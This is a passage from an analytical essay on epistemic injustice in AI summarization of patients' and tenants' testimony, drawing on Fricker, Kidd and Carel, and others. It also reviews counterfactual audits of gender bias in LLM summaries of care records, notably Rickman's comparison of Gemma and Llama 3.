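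Fricker also discusses Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who is tried in Alabama in 1935 for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat the girl led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors convict him anyway. On Fricker's reading, they sincerely think he is guilty because prejudice has shaped how they hear him. She calls this injustice systematic because racial prejudice also affects the rest of Robinson's life. An incidental testimonial injustice is confined to one setting, such as when a panel of journal referees has a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and gives too little credit to anyone who uses it. Since referees judge written work, her account covers writing as well as speech.

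Fricker counts a credibility deficit as a testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it. She imagines a philosopher of ethics who looks a man up online, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. The philosopher gives his opinion on a debate in ethics less weight than she would give a colleague's, although he is an ethicist too. Fricker regards this as an innocent error. Even if the philosopher had searched carelessly, Fricker would call it a stupid mistake but not a testimonial injustice, because no prejudice was involved. The prejudice requirement causes most of the difficulty in applying her account to machines.

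Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when someone can't make an experience understood because shared concepts for it are missing, and they are missing because people like her have had little part in shaping them. Before medicine recognized postpartum depression, women who had it struggled to make sense of it, and their husbands and doctors were suspicious of their accounts. Women had the same trouble describing sexual harassment at work before the concept existed. No individual hearer creates such a gap, so Fricker calls this injustice "purely structural". Later philosophers, including Trystan Goetze, pointed out that a group may have good concepts of its own that more powerful people have not adopted.

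### Patients as speakers

Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, apply both ideas to people with chronic physical illnesses. They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits, in which doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average and let only 17 patients finish their opening statement. Kidd and Carel argue that people often see the ill as confused, overwrought or prone to moaning, and so believe them less than they should. These stereotypes can survive contrary evidence, because someone who hears a patient give a clear account may decide that the patient is just having a good day.

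Kidd and Carel also borrow two narrower ideas from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, and both apply directly to summarizing. Participatory prejudice is the assumption that someone can't judge what is relevant, and informational prejudice is the assumption that she has no relevant information to offer. Clinicians ask patients about symptoms and side effects but, according to Kidd and Carel, tend to classify worries about isolation or feeling estranged from one's own body as "subjective" and often do nothing about them. A patient may care intensely about a problem, such as incontinence, that clinicians consider medically minor. Kidd and Carel think most ill people can describe such experiences well in ordinary words, but that these descriptions have little influence on clinical decisions.

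Kidd and Carel don't claim that patients are always reliable. Dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make people less reliable, and doctors often understand parts of an illness better than the patient does. Kidd and Carel also blame short consultations and standardized protocols. A doctor who is running late may cut off a patient she fully believes, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem is prejudice.

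### Discounting, translating and omitting

A summarizer discounts a statement by keeping it but making it less believable. For example, in the landlord's version of the tenant's statement, she "claims" to have telephoned him. If she deserved to be believed and prejudice explains the choice of verb, this is testimonial injustice, and a neutral verb would correct it.

Translating a statement means restating it in concepts that the speaker might reject. The tenant told her landlord that she would pay the rest of the rent when he fixed the boiler. She may see this as withholding rent until he made a repair he owed her, but in the case file it is "arrears". Changing a verb would not help, because nothing in the file casts doubt on her. Somebody would have to ask her whether she accepts the term. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls the serious version of this contributory injustice. The Internet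 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the hearer in such cases as "willfully insensitive" to the speaker's own ways of interpreting things. Many translations are harmless. A doctor who writes "dyspnea" for "I can't get my breath" helps her colleagues, and the patient would probably agree that it means the same thing.

A summary may omit something because of informational prejudice, or merely because a form has no suitable heading for it. A summary can also keep a speaker's facts but drop her reasons. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) describes epistemic objectification as treating someone as a mere source of information, without "their own perspective, reasons, and standing". The case file comes close to this when it lists the tenant's reasons only as "factors".

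Some omissions happen before anyone writes a summary. Dotson calls it "testimonial smothering" when speakers hold back because they expect a hostile response. Ursin and Salloch worry that patients will censor themselves if an AI scribe makes them feel watched. Comparing the summary with the transcript can't reveal this self-censorship, because the patient never said the words.

### Extending the account to generative AI

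Kay and colleagues divide epistemic injustice involving generative AI into four forms:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a model repeats prejudices from its training text to a huge audience. In a test that the company NewsGuard ran in January 2023, GPT-3.5 went along with 80 percent of 100 requests for false stories. One story called the grieving families of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors".
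- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan, for instance, made racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a model lacks the concepts it needs to represent someone's experience. The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the wide grins of a modern American selfie.
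- **Hermeneutical access injustice:** some people get worse information because of who they are. GPT-3.5 reported higher death tolls from Israeli airstrikes in Arabic than in Hebrew.

These examples illustrate the categories but are not evidence about current summarizers, because none of them is a summary, the NewsGuard testers asked for the falsehoods, and the models are old. Amplification and hermeneutical ignorance are the forms most likely to occur in ordinary summarizing. A model that wrote "claims" because its training text often uses that verb for a certain kind of speaker would be amplifying a prejudice. Kay and colleagues attribute hermeneutical ignorance to a model's lack of bodily and cultural experience, which may overstate the obstacle for summarizers. A summarizer can keep the speaker's word for an experience without understanding the experience, and a human clerk who has never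 been ill also lacks the experience of illness.

They also point out that when AI is involved, the injustice depends on people trusting the machine too much as well as trusting the speaker too little. A housing manager who treats the case file as fact has no reason to call the tenant before deciding, while one who treats it as a fallible account may do so.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a summarizer can take part in testimonial injustice has five premises:

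1. A hearer wrongs a speaker by giving her less credibility than the evidence supports because of prejudice about who she is.
2. Many people judge a speaker from a summary and never hear her.
3. A summary can lead them to give her less credibility than her own words deserve.
4. Some summaries do this because of prejudice about who she is.
5. A summarizer that creates or passes on such a deficit takes part in the wrong, even if it has no beliefs.

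The first premise comes from Fricker and applies only if the speaker deserves more credibility than she gets. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) quotes the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov's example that airline passengers have a deep interest in a safe flight, but that doesn't entitle them to a say in how to fly the plane. The second premise is plainly true of hospitals and housing offices.

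The experiment with trainees and the sickle cell notes supports the third premise when a whole note is slanted. The evidence for single words is weaker, because in the headline experiment attribution affected belief only weakly and inconsistently.

The third premise doesn't require a system that can believe or doubt anyone. Ursin and Salloch hold that current AI scribes lack intentionality, roughly the capacity to act on beliefs and intentions of their own. If so, an AI scribe never disbelieves a patient. But a typist who copies out "the patient claims" without thinking about it affects the next reader just as much as one who doubts the patient. The reader decides how much credibility to give the patient, and the summary influences that decision.

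### Is prejudice needed, or is a pattern enough?

The fourth premise is harder to defend, because if the summarizer has no beliefs and the reader merely trusts a document, the resulting credibility deficit resembles the philosopher's innocent mistake about the ethicist.

Often, though, an earlier writer was prejudiced. Suppose a doctor distrusts a patient because she is Black and writes that she "claims" to take her pills. A model condenses the notes and keeps the verb, and a second doctor, who has no such prejudice, believes the patient less than he otherwise would. Fricker's definition requires prejudice in the hearer, so only the first doctor commits a testimonial injustice, even though the summary spreads its effect to the second. A small change to the definition would cover prejudice anywhere between the speaker and the final reader, and the definition would still rest on what Fricker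 calls the "ethical poison" of prejudice. Several large studies found more discrediting language in notes about Black patients, so such cases probably occur, although the studies can't identify any particular one.

In other cases nobody may be prejudiced. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that remove undesirable text before training and three guardrails that suppress undesirable output afterward. These systems disproportionately flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, women and Central Americans. The audit covered sentences about these groups, not testimony by them, but a model trained on the filtered text would still learn from fewer examples of how people describe them. In a more direct example from Ursin and Salloch, speech recognition often works less well for people with strong accents, nonstandard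 dialects or speech impairments, so an AI scribe may garble or drop what they say. Ursin and Salloch call this a form of testimonial injustice, but by Fricker's definition it is only an error, even if the engineers were careless.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks such injustice can occur without a prejudiced hearer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people favor their own group and come to see the world as their associates do. These habits are harmless within a group, but in a segregated and unequal society they lead the advantaged to disregard what everyone else says. Anderson considers this a structural form of testimonial injustice, and she proposes integrating the groups as well as making individuals listen better.

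Anderson's view suits summarizers better than Fricker's, but the pattern has to consist of undeserved credibility deficits, because a pattern alone may reflect real differences in reliability. If summaries express more doubt about accounts from patients with advanced dementia, for example, that doubt may be warranted. Blame is a separate matter that depends on what people knew. A vendor that learns its product garbles a dialect and keeps selling it unchanged can no longer call the errors innocent.

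### The model, the designer or the person who signs

The fifth premise is only that the summarizer takes part in the wrong. Ursin and Salloch describe that part in the strongest terms. They call an AI scribe an epistemic agent, meaning something that takes part in producing knowledge and controls what people come to believe, because it selects and rearranges the information that becomes the record. But they class a human medical scribe as a "recorder under supervision". This distinction is doubtful, because a human scribe who drafts a note also selects and rearranges information, so by that criterion either both are epistemic agents or neither is.

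The label is a useful reminder that a draft note isn't a transcript, but it doesn't make the software blameworthy. Ursin and Salloch agree that AI scribes are not full agents. They describe the scribes' agency as "tethered" to the choices of designers, institutions and users, and leave responsibility with the physician. That is reasonable for a consultation she attended, because she heard the patient and can correct a draft that says "claims" if she didn't doubt what he said. But someone who signs a summary of old records may never have met the patient.

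*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) shows how responsibility can spread further. It discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients on their risk of opioid misuse. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis who had a high score, without letting her explain. Her record, and therefore her score, was later found to include her pet's medication. Doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and even the loss of their licenses, so the system can override their knowledge as well as the patient's.

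Responsibility for a written summary divides in much the same way as responsibility for a score, though a score is much cruder. The designers of a summarizer choose its headings and decide whose speech to test it on. Managers decide how much time staff have to check drafts. The person who signs the summary is responsible for the errors she could have noticed, which may be few if she has 30 seconds and no transcript.

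### Professionals have to weigh what people say

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, think writers in this field find injustice too readily. They found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine. They also found no agreed way to recognize it, since some published cases rest only on a patient's complaint and others only on an observer's impression.

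Nielsen and colleagues reexamine the case that opened an earlier article by Carel and Kidd. A doctor is stitching a woman after childbirth. She says that it really hurts and asks whether he is using an anesthetic. He replies that there is no need because he is nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that he had not fully registered her pain, or had not thought it worth a response. Nielsen and colleagues answer that if he had one stitch left, injecting an anesthetic would have hurt her more. He may have believed her completely and only failed to explain his decision. Omissions from a summary are similarly ambiguous, because the writer may have disbelieved a complaint or judged it unimportant.

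Nielsen and colleagues also defend a doctor who complained that patients say irrelevant things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts". They argue that ignoring such a remark on purpose is a medical judgment, whereas the prejudice in Fricker's account is unintentional. But a deliberate judgment can rest on a prejudice that the doctor hasn't noticed, which is what Kidd and Carel mean by participatory prejudice. Deciding how much a statement matters is also different from deciding whether to record it. A doctor who gives the remark no weight can still write it down for a colleague who might see a connection, but the colleague can't consider it if a summarizer leaves it out.

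Their demand for evidence is fair, and in one respect it is easier to meet for a model than for a doctor. Researchers can change the patient's name and run the model again, but they can't erase a doctor's first impression of a patient. Changing the name can reveal unequal treatment without showing its cause.

### Human notes also leave things out

Ursin and Salloch worry that patients and doctors will start saying only what seems worth recording, which would remove small talk from the visit itself. They are less concerned that notes omit small talk, which doctors rarely recorded anyway. A vendor's default setting can also affect more patients than one doctor's habit of leaving something out, because it can apply in every clinic that buys the product.

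Hummel argues that critics of medical AI should compare it with whatever it would replace. He says relying too heavily on a computer is not in itself epistemic injustice, because people may do so for reasons unrelated to prejudice. If a well-tested tool is more accurate than patients and clinicians about a specific question, preferring its answer may do them no injustice. He accepts that NarxCare fails this test. Even where an injustice occurs, he thinks other benefits to patients could in principle outweigh it.

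Hummel is mainly discussing risk scores, which researchers can check against outcomes such as addiction. Some details in a summary can be checked similarly, such as whether the patient said she takes 20 milligrams or 40. If an AI scribe gets more of these details right than a tired doctor typing from memory, patients are better off with the scribe. But accurate details don't determine what the note should be about. Hummel separates deciding what the problem is from solving it, and accepts that people may suffer injustice at the first stage. The patient is also usually the best authority on what frightens her or what she wants from treatment.

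If an AI scribe unfairly discredits one patient in 50 where doctors discredited one in 20, a hospital has good reason to adopt it, but the scribe still wrongs that one patient, who has a legitimate complaint. Hummel also warns that demanding proof can be unjust. For example, a rule that accepts only test results as evidence would reject the accounts of people with fibromyalgia from the start.

### A tool that keeps the patient's account

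The same technology could make patients harder to ignore. Ursin and Salloch suggest that an AI scribe could preserve the patient's account in her own words, which a doctor would find harder to play down than his own paraphrase. Researchers could also look for patterns across many such accounts and begin to describe conditions that patients now struggle to explain, which would address hermeneutical injustice. Hummel thinks AI might lend credibility to people whom clinicians would otherwise doubt, although he admits that needing AI to be believed could itself be a symptom of injustice. Kay and colleagues propose searching large collections of text for stories that discredit a group and having members of that group judge the results. Kay and colleagues are warier of software that rates credibility automatically, because it could itself cause testimonial injustice.

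Keeping the speaker's words would help most with translation and omission, because a later reader could check what she said. It would do less to counter a reader's prejudice. The jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* heard Tom Robinson's own words, and when he said he felt sorry for the white girl, they held it against him.

Verbatim records also carry risks for patients and doctors. Ursin and Salloch note that stored recordings and transcripts are a target for hackers and conflict with rules that limit how much personal data an organization may keep. If a transcript differs from the signed note, a lawyer may be able to obtain the transcript and use the difference against the doctor. Some vendors delete these records, which protects privacy but leaves the patient without a record of her original words if she later disputes the note.

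## Does a model summarize the same case differently for a man and a woman?

Researchers can check whether a model treats people unequally with a counterfactual audit. They change one attribute of the person, such as gender, keep the rest of the text fixed and compare the outputs. For a summarizer, it works like this:

1. Take a real record, such as a social worker's description of an older woman's needs.
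2. Write a second version about a man. "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith" and "she" becomes "he".
3. Check that the two versions match in every other way.
4. Have the model summarize each version many times.
5. Compare the man's summaries with the woman's, record by record.

Both versions describe the same case, unlike notes about different patients, so a consistent difference between their summaries must come from how the model responds to the swapped words.

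The audit relies on a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Let A stand for the person's gender, X for everything else about her and Ŷ for the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair to her if, for every possible output y and any other gender a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x)

The arrow means "set to". In words, changing her gender and nothing else should leave every possible output exactly as likely as before. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that swapping words only approximates this. A real man of 87 might have had a different job, marriage and medical history, but the audit only tests whether the model reacts to "Mr" and "he".

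Swapping the patient's gender doesn't work for some records because it changes what other details mean. A history of mastectomy would mean something different in a man's file, and domestic violence might too. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models rank emergency patients by urgency, leaves out pregnancy and sex-specific complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. It also includes swaps that change only the name, such as "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", to see how much a model reacts to a new name when the gender stays the same.

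### Why one summary of each version is not enough

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two summaries of the same record can differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured similar variation in models' medical decisions. They ran each of sixteen invented cases ten times, unchanged, and recorded six yes-or-no choices, such as whether to admit the patient. Pairs of identical runs disagreed 8.7 percent of the time for their main model, and the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models. An auditor who ran the male and female versions of each case only once would therefore see some decisions change even if gender had no effect.

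Subtracting this background rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model recommends home care in 50 percent of runs for a man and 60 percent for an otherwise identical woman. A run for the man and a run for the woman would disagree 50 percent of the time, but two runs for the same person would disagree about 49 percent of the time. In general, a gap of d between the two probabilities adds only d² to the flip rate. Here d² is 0.1², or one percentage point.

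It is better to count which way the flips go. In this example, 60 percent of them would favor the woman. Even then, a model that favors women in some cases and men in others can look fair overall, so judging how it treats one case requires running both versions repeatedly. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoided most of the randomness by switching off random sampling, although Bellibatlu and colleagues found two models that still sometimes gave different answers to the same input at the equivalent setting.

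### An audit of 617 care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the most detailed audit of this kind on summaries. The source texts were "pen portraits" of older people's needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman started with 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words, then removed duplicates, those over 500 words, and those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts.

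Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling of the remaining portraits and then wrote the gender-swapped versions. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in number of sentences or in sentence length, not counting gendered words. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models summarized both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two older models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each model summarized each version six times, with a different length limit each time. This made 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), gives the figure as 29,616 pairs, but that is the number of single summaries.)

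Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. To measure tone, Rickman scored each sentence with two existing programs: SiEBERT, which labels it positive or negative, and Regard, which gives a score from 0 to 1. Rickman rejected another program because it scored the male and female versions of the same source text differently. Rickman then used a mixed-effects regression to estimate the gender gap for each model, allowing for the length limit and for some records being more negative than others.

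Rickman compared topics by counting words from lists for physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language. Finally, Rickman compared the frequency of every word. Some of the thousands of words will differ by chance, so Rickman treated a word's frequency as different only if it passed both a chi-squared or similar test on the totals, corrected for the number of tests, and a regression that accounted for which record the word came from.

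| Model | Extra positive sentences for women, per 100 (SiEBERT) | Physical health terms, women / men | Mental health terms, women / men | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.2 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.6 (not significant) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | 0 |
| BART | 0.9 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | 21 |
| T5 | −1.0 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | 2 |

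### How Gemma's summaries differed

Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women, 8 percent more mental health terms and 10 percent more physical appearance terms. For physical health, that is less than one extra term in every five summaries. Regard also rated the women's summaries as more positive, but by only 0.007. The two programs' scores were barely correlated (0.09).

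A more positive summary may be worse for the woman, because councils allocate care according to need and a summary can sound more positive by leaving out an illness.

Gemma used "unable" 373 times in men's summaries and 276 times in women's, and "complex" 167 times in men's and 105 times in women's. It used "despite" more for women, often to introduce how well they were coping. It also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", rather than the person, as in "Mr Smith has care needs". The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's.

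An opening like that takes up space in a short summary, which may be why some diagnoses disappeared. But the gap in sentiment did not noticeably depend on the length limit, so lack of space probably isn't the whole explanation.

The following extracts come from summaries of matched versions:

| Model | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
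| Gemma | "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| Gemma | "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| Gemma | "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
| BART | No such sentence | "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" |
| T5 | "He is fine" | "She was dishevelled" |

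Rickman chose these extracts to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how often such differences occur. Most of the Gemma sentences would pass a check against the source. "Healthcare needs" accurately describes someone with a broken neck, but a manager deciding whom to visit first would learn very little from it.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men. A search of all the summaries for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones, 11 for women and 7 for men. Gemma had therefore mostly left out women's conditions rather than added to men's.

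Some of the most striking word counts are weak evidence. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, but that is only 19 uses in 7,404 summaries. Each version of a record produced six summaries, so three records could account for all 18 uses for men. BART showed the opposite pattern, with 18 uses for women and none for men. T5 used "gardening" 25 times for men and never for women, which probably reflects a few records that mention gardening more than a general tendency in T5.

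Gemma used more mental health terms for men. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article from September 2026, misreports this result, describing Gemma as softening women's physical conditions into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". BART was the model that used "emotional" more for women, though it used "anxious" more for men.

### Llama 3 showed no comparable difference

Llama 3's summaries of the same records showed none of these patterns. The gap in sentiment between men and women was not significant with either program, all four kinds of vocabulary appeared about equally often for both, and no individual word passed both tests.

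The study was also large enough that it would probably have detected a gap in Llama 3 as large as Gemma's. Rickman's estimate of Llama 3's gap on SiEBERT has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.8 sentences per 100, so the true gap is unlikely to exceed 1.4, a third of Gemma's. Rickman repeated the audit on about 400 synthetic case notes and again found differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

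Llama 3 had prepared the texts and helped compile the word lists, which might have given it some advantage, but the check on matching sentences limited how much gender bias it could have introduced into the source texts. The two models are similar in age and size, so Gemma's differences were not inevitable when using an LLM. A council that had tested both models could have avoided them by choosing Llama 3.

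LSE reports that over half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. Many councils may not know themselves. Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was current (Technology Magazine, *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*) and that Gemma is not intended for medical use (Digital Watch, *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*). The first reply is a good reason to test the newer version, but not to assume that it is fair.

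### A small average can include a serious case

Rickman reports averages over hundreds of records, and an average can look harmless when a few people are badly affected. Suppose an auditor has 20 pairs of summaries and counts the health problems in each. The men's summaries mention 80 problems in total and the women's 76, a gap of 5 percent, close to Gemma's. These invented figures show where the gap comes from:

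| Problems mentioned, man minus woman | Number of pairs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 | 13 | 0 |
| +1 | 3 | +3 |
| +4 | 1 | +4 |
| All pairs | 20 | +4 |

The average difference is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 problems per pair. There is no net difference across nineteen of the pairs. In the remaining pair, the man's summary mentions a fall, a fracture, delirium, an infection and diabetes, while the woman's mentions only diabetes. The average would also be 0.2 if four of the women's summaries had each omitted one minor complaint instead.

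With 20 pairs, this difference would not be statistically significant. The standard deviation is about 1.06, so the standard error is 1.06 ÷ √20, or 0.24, which is larger than the average. If the same pattern held across 617 pairs, the standard error would fall to about 0.04 and the result would be highly significant. The summaries for about 31 women would then each omit four of their health problems. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the average difference, but it doesn't measure how much harm any one person suffers.

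The auditor would still need to summarize the worst pair again. If further runs usually mention the woman's fracture, the model omitted it by chance, which is still an error but not one caused by her gender. If they keep mentioning the man's fracture and omitting hers, the model is treating the two differently. Rickman makes a similar point about BART, which used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference is not statistically significant, but a single summary that calls a woman's decisions unwise could affect her care.

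### Inclusion bias and hallucination bias

Rickman's distinction between leaving things out and making them up comes from Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* (2023). They define inclusion bias as a summarizer being more likely to mention people from one group than equally prominent people from another. Hallucination bias means that the people a summarizer adds who aren't in the source belong disproportionately to one group. The two biases need different remedies because a perfectly faithful summarizer would have no hallucination bias but could still leave out every woman in the article.

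The definitions need some adapting for care records. A news article mentions many people, and a summarizer can omit some of them. A pen portrait has one main subject, so Rickman applies inclusion bias to topics and asks whether the subject's illnesses appear in the summary. Rickman uses a separate term, linguistic bias, for describing the same topic in different words. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) applies the original distinction to speakers in debates.

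Steen and Markert also warn against auditing summaries of ordinary news. In two standard collections of articles, 62 and 74 percent of gendered words were male. Articles with more male words were more often about sports, and those with more female words about family. A summarizer that keeps more sports news would therefore mention more men even if it ignored gender.

To show how misleading this can be, they built some simple summarizers. One picked sentences at random. Another was deliberately sexist, choosing sentences with the most male words in sports articles and the most female words in family articles. They first measured bias as the distance from an equal split, with 0 meaning no bias. On one collection, the random summarizer scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. Adjusting for the share of men in the articles lowered the random summarizer's score to 0.02 and raised the sexist one's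 to 0.10. But with that adjustment, a summarizer that merely kept more sentences from sports articles scored 0.14, worse than the sexist one.

They solved this by assigning names and pronouns at random, so that gender was no longer linked to any topic. They made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles, and in each version half the people were men and half were women. They tested seven models from the BART, Pegasus and Llama 2 families and found almost no inclusion bias. To confirm that their measure worked, they told one Llama 2 model to focus on women, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

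One BART model's summaries mentioned men who were not in the source text 238 times and women who were not in it 29 times. Many of these people were real CNN contributors, such as David Frum, whom the summaries wrongly credited as authors. Another BART model described women as the "first woman" or "first female" in a post 23 times, and a man as the "first man" once. When Steen and Markert repeated the test with names typical of Black and White Americans, only one model showed a clear bias in whom it included, favoring the Black names.

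Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran these tests on eight later models. Inclusion bias was again low, at 0.09 or less. Hallucination bias ranged from 0.26 to 0.50, with Claude 4 highest. This score measures how unevenly the invented people divide between men and women, not how many there are, so it can't support the paper's conclusion that Claude 4 "struggles with hallucination". The score is 0 whenever a model invents men and women in equal numbers, even hundreds of them, and a model that invented only one man in a thousand summaries would get the maximum of 0.5.

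Low inclusion bias in these tests is also only modest evidence of low bias in summaries of care records. Steen and Markert caution that news is easy to summarize because the important facts usually come first. A pen portrait has no such order, so the model has to select the important facts without relying on their position.

### Newer models, race and age

Most of the larger audits of recent models test decisions rather than summaries. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on 56 cases, changing the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or only implied by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons in the main panel remained significant after correction, and all differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences within a single model favored Black patients. The results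 for strong painkillers were less precise, and in the smaller of their two studies a gap of about 20 percentage points remained possible.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Other decision audits have found gender effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, also by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of urgency ratings, depending on the model. But Bellibatlu and colleagues note that it did not report how often ratings changed when nothing was swapped, so some of those changes may be random. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in notes on 50 real heart patients and found that this significantly affected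 the accuracy of GPT-4o's diagnoses.

These results don't predict what a summarizer will do, because a model can give a man and a woman the same pain score and still describe the woman's pain more vaguely. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) also uses Rickman's method. It includes a tool that swaps the gender in artificial hospital notes and has other models compare the discharge summaries. Subbiah and colleagues studied race and gender in summaries of life stories by telling the model which group the narrator belonged to.

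*LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) examined summaries of medical research and found that models retained information about some age groups better than others. Prompting the models to attend to age made the summaries more specific but also increased invented details, especially from Qwen. The study concerned groups of research participants, not individual patients.

Age and disability are also harder to swap than gender. A fall is more dangerous at 85 than at 35, so a good summary should treat the two cases differently. Removing the mention of a wheelchair from a care record changes the needs it describes. An auditor could vary a disability that is irrelevant to the request, such as deafness in a complaint about a broken boiler, and check whether the summary still includes the rest of the complaint.

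### Two equal summaries can both be unfair

Rickman did not measure care decisions, so the study doesn't show whether women would get less help. The concern is reasonable, because managers who don't know a person may rely on a summary, but a social worker would normally also assess that person face to face.

Removing records about domestic violence made the comparison cleaner, but it also excluded cases where a poor summary could put a woman in danger. A summarizer that describes mobility problems the same way for men and women might still describe a husband's violence as "family difficulties". An auditor can't test for this by changing the pronouns, and would need people who understand such cases to read the summaries.

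An audit also compares the summaries only with each other. A model would pass if it left the broken neck out of both versions, or wrote "claims" whenever anyone reported pain, even though it would serve both the man and the woman badly. Rickman found that Llama 3 did not noticeably favor either gender, but this doesn't establish that its summaries were good.

Finally, the source record may already be slanted, like the notes that express more doubt about Black patients. If social workers describe women's needs more mildly than men's, a model that copies the mild wording into both summaries passes the audit, but women would still be worse off. In Rickman's data, adding each person's actual age, gender and ethnicity to the regression did not help predict how positive the summaries were. This counts against a large difference in tone between the original records about women and men, but a sentiment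 score can't detect an illness that the social worker never wrote down.

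## What happens to a life story when a model summarizes it?

In the gender audit of care records, the models worked from a social worker's description of each person. The transcript of a life-story interview contains the speaker's own account of her life. Psychologists study such interviews to learn how people make sense of what has happened to them, and some researchers now use LLMs to help read them. Subbiah and colleagues studied what outlook a model brings to that work, using an idea that social scientists usually apply to themselves.

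### Positionality

Two researchers with different backgrounds can find different themes in the same interview, so many social scientists now publish a short positionality statement. According to the University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief*, it explains how the researchers' identities relate to their topic and to the people they studied.

According to the EQUATOR Network's guidance *Researcher characteristics and reflexivity*, qualitative researchers should describe their identity, training, assumptions and hypotheses, and their relationships with participants, including any authority over them. The guidance advises against listing these characteristics as limitations, since much qualitative work accepts the interpreter as part of the method.

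*I want to lift my people up* (Mayukha, Guzman and colleagues, 2024) examines how 70 Black Americans in their fifties talked about race while telling their life stories. The first author describes herself as an Indian American woman in her late twenties who had organized community dialogues about race. The last author is a white man in his late sixties who grew up in a segregated Midwestern city. To find the relevant scenes, the first three authors read a sample of interviews and listed words they connected with race, such as "hair", "ancestor" and "South Side". They acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped this list, and therefore which parts of the interviews they analyzed.

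Some researchers think positionality statements do more harm than good. *Positionality and Its Problems* argues that nobody can write a credible one, because the same standpoint that limits a researcher's work also limits her description of herself. It also argues that science reduces bias through collective checking, not through authors' biographies, and that personal disclosures threaten impartial judgment. Supporters argue in *Rethinking Transparency and Rigor from a Qualitative Open Science Perspective* that readers can draw better-informed conclusions when they know how the researchers influenced the work. In *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, Cordoba would extend the practice to quantitative studies.

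Subbiah and colleagues measure each model's standpoint from outside, by comparing its summaries with the original interviews and charting which groups' stories it changes, and in what direction. They call this chart a positionality portrait. They use this method because a model has no biography to disclose, and any description it gave of its standpoint would be more generated text.

This avoids the objection about self-description and is closer to the collective checking that critics of positionality statements prefer. People still decide what to measure, however, so it doesn't remove human standpoints.

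### The interviews and the summaries

The 154 interviews come from a long-running study at Northwestern University, which recruited Black and white adults in late midlife from Chicago and its suburbs. According to Mayukha and colleagues, who used the same study, the interviewer first asked participants to think of their lives as a book and summarize each chapter. Later questions covered high points, low points, losses and regrets. Subbiah and colleagues gave the models only the answer about chapters.

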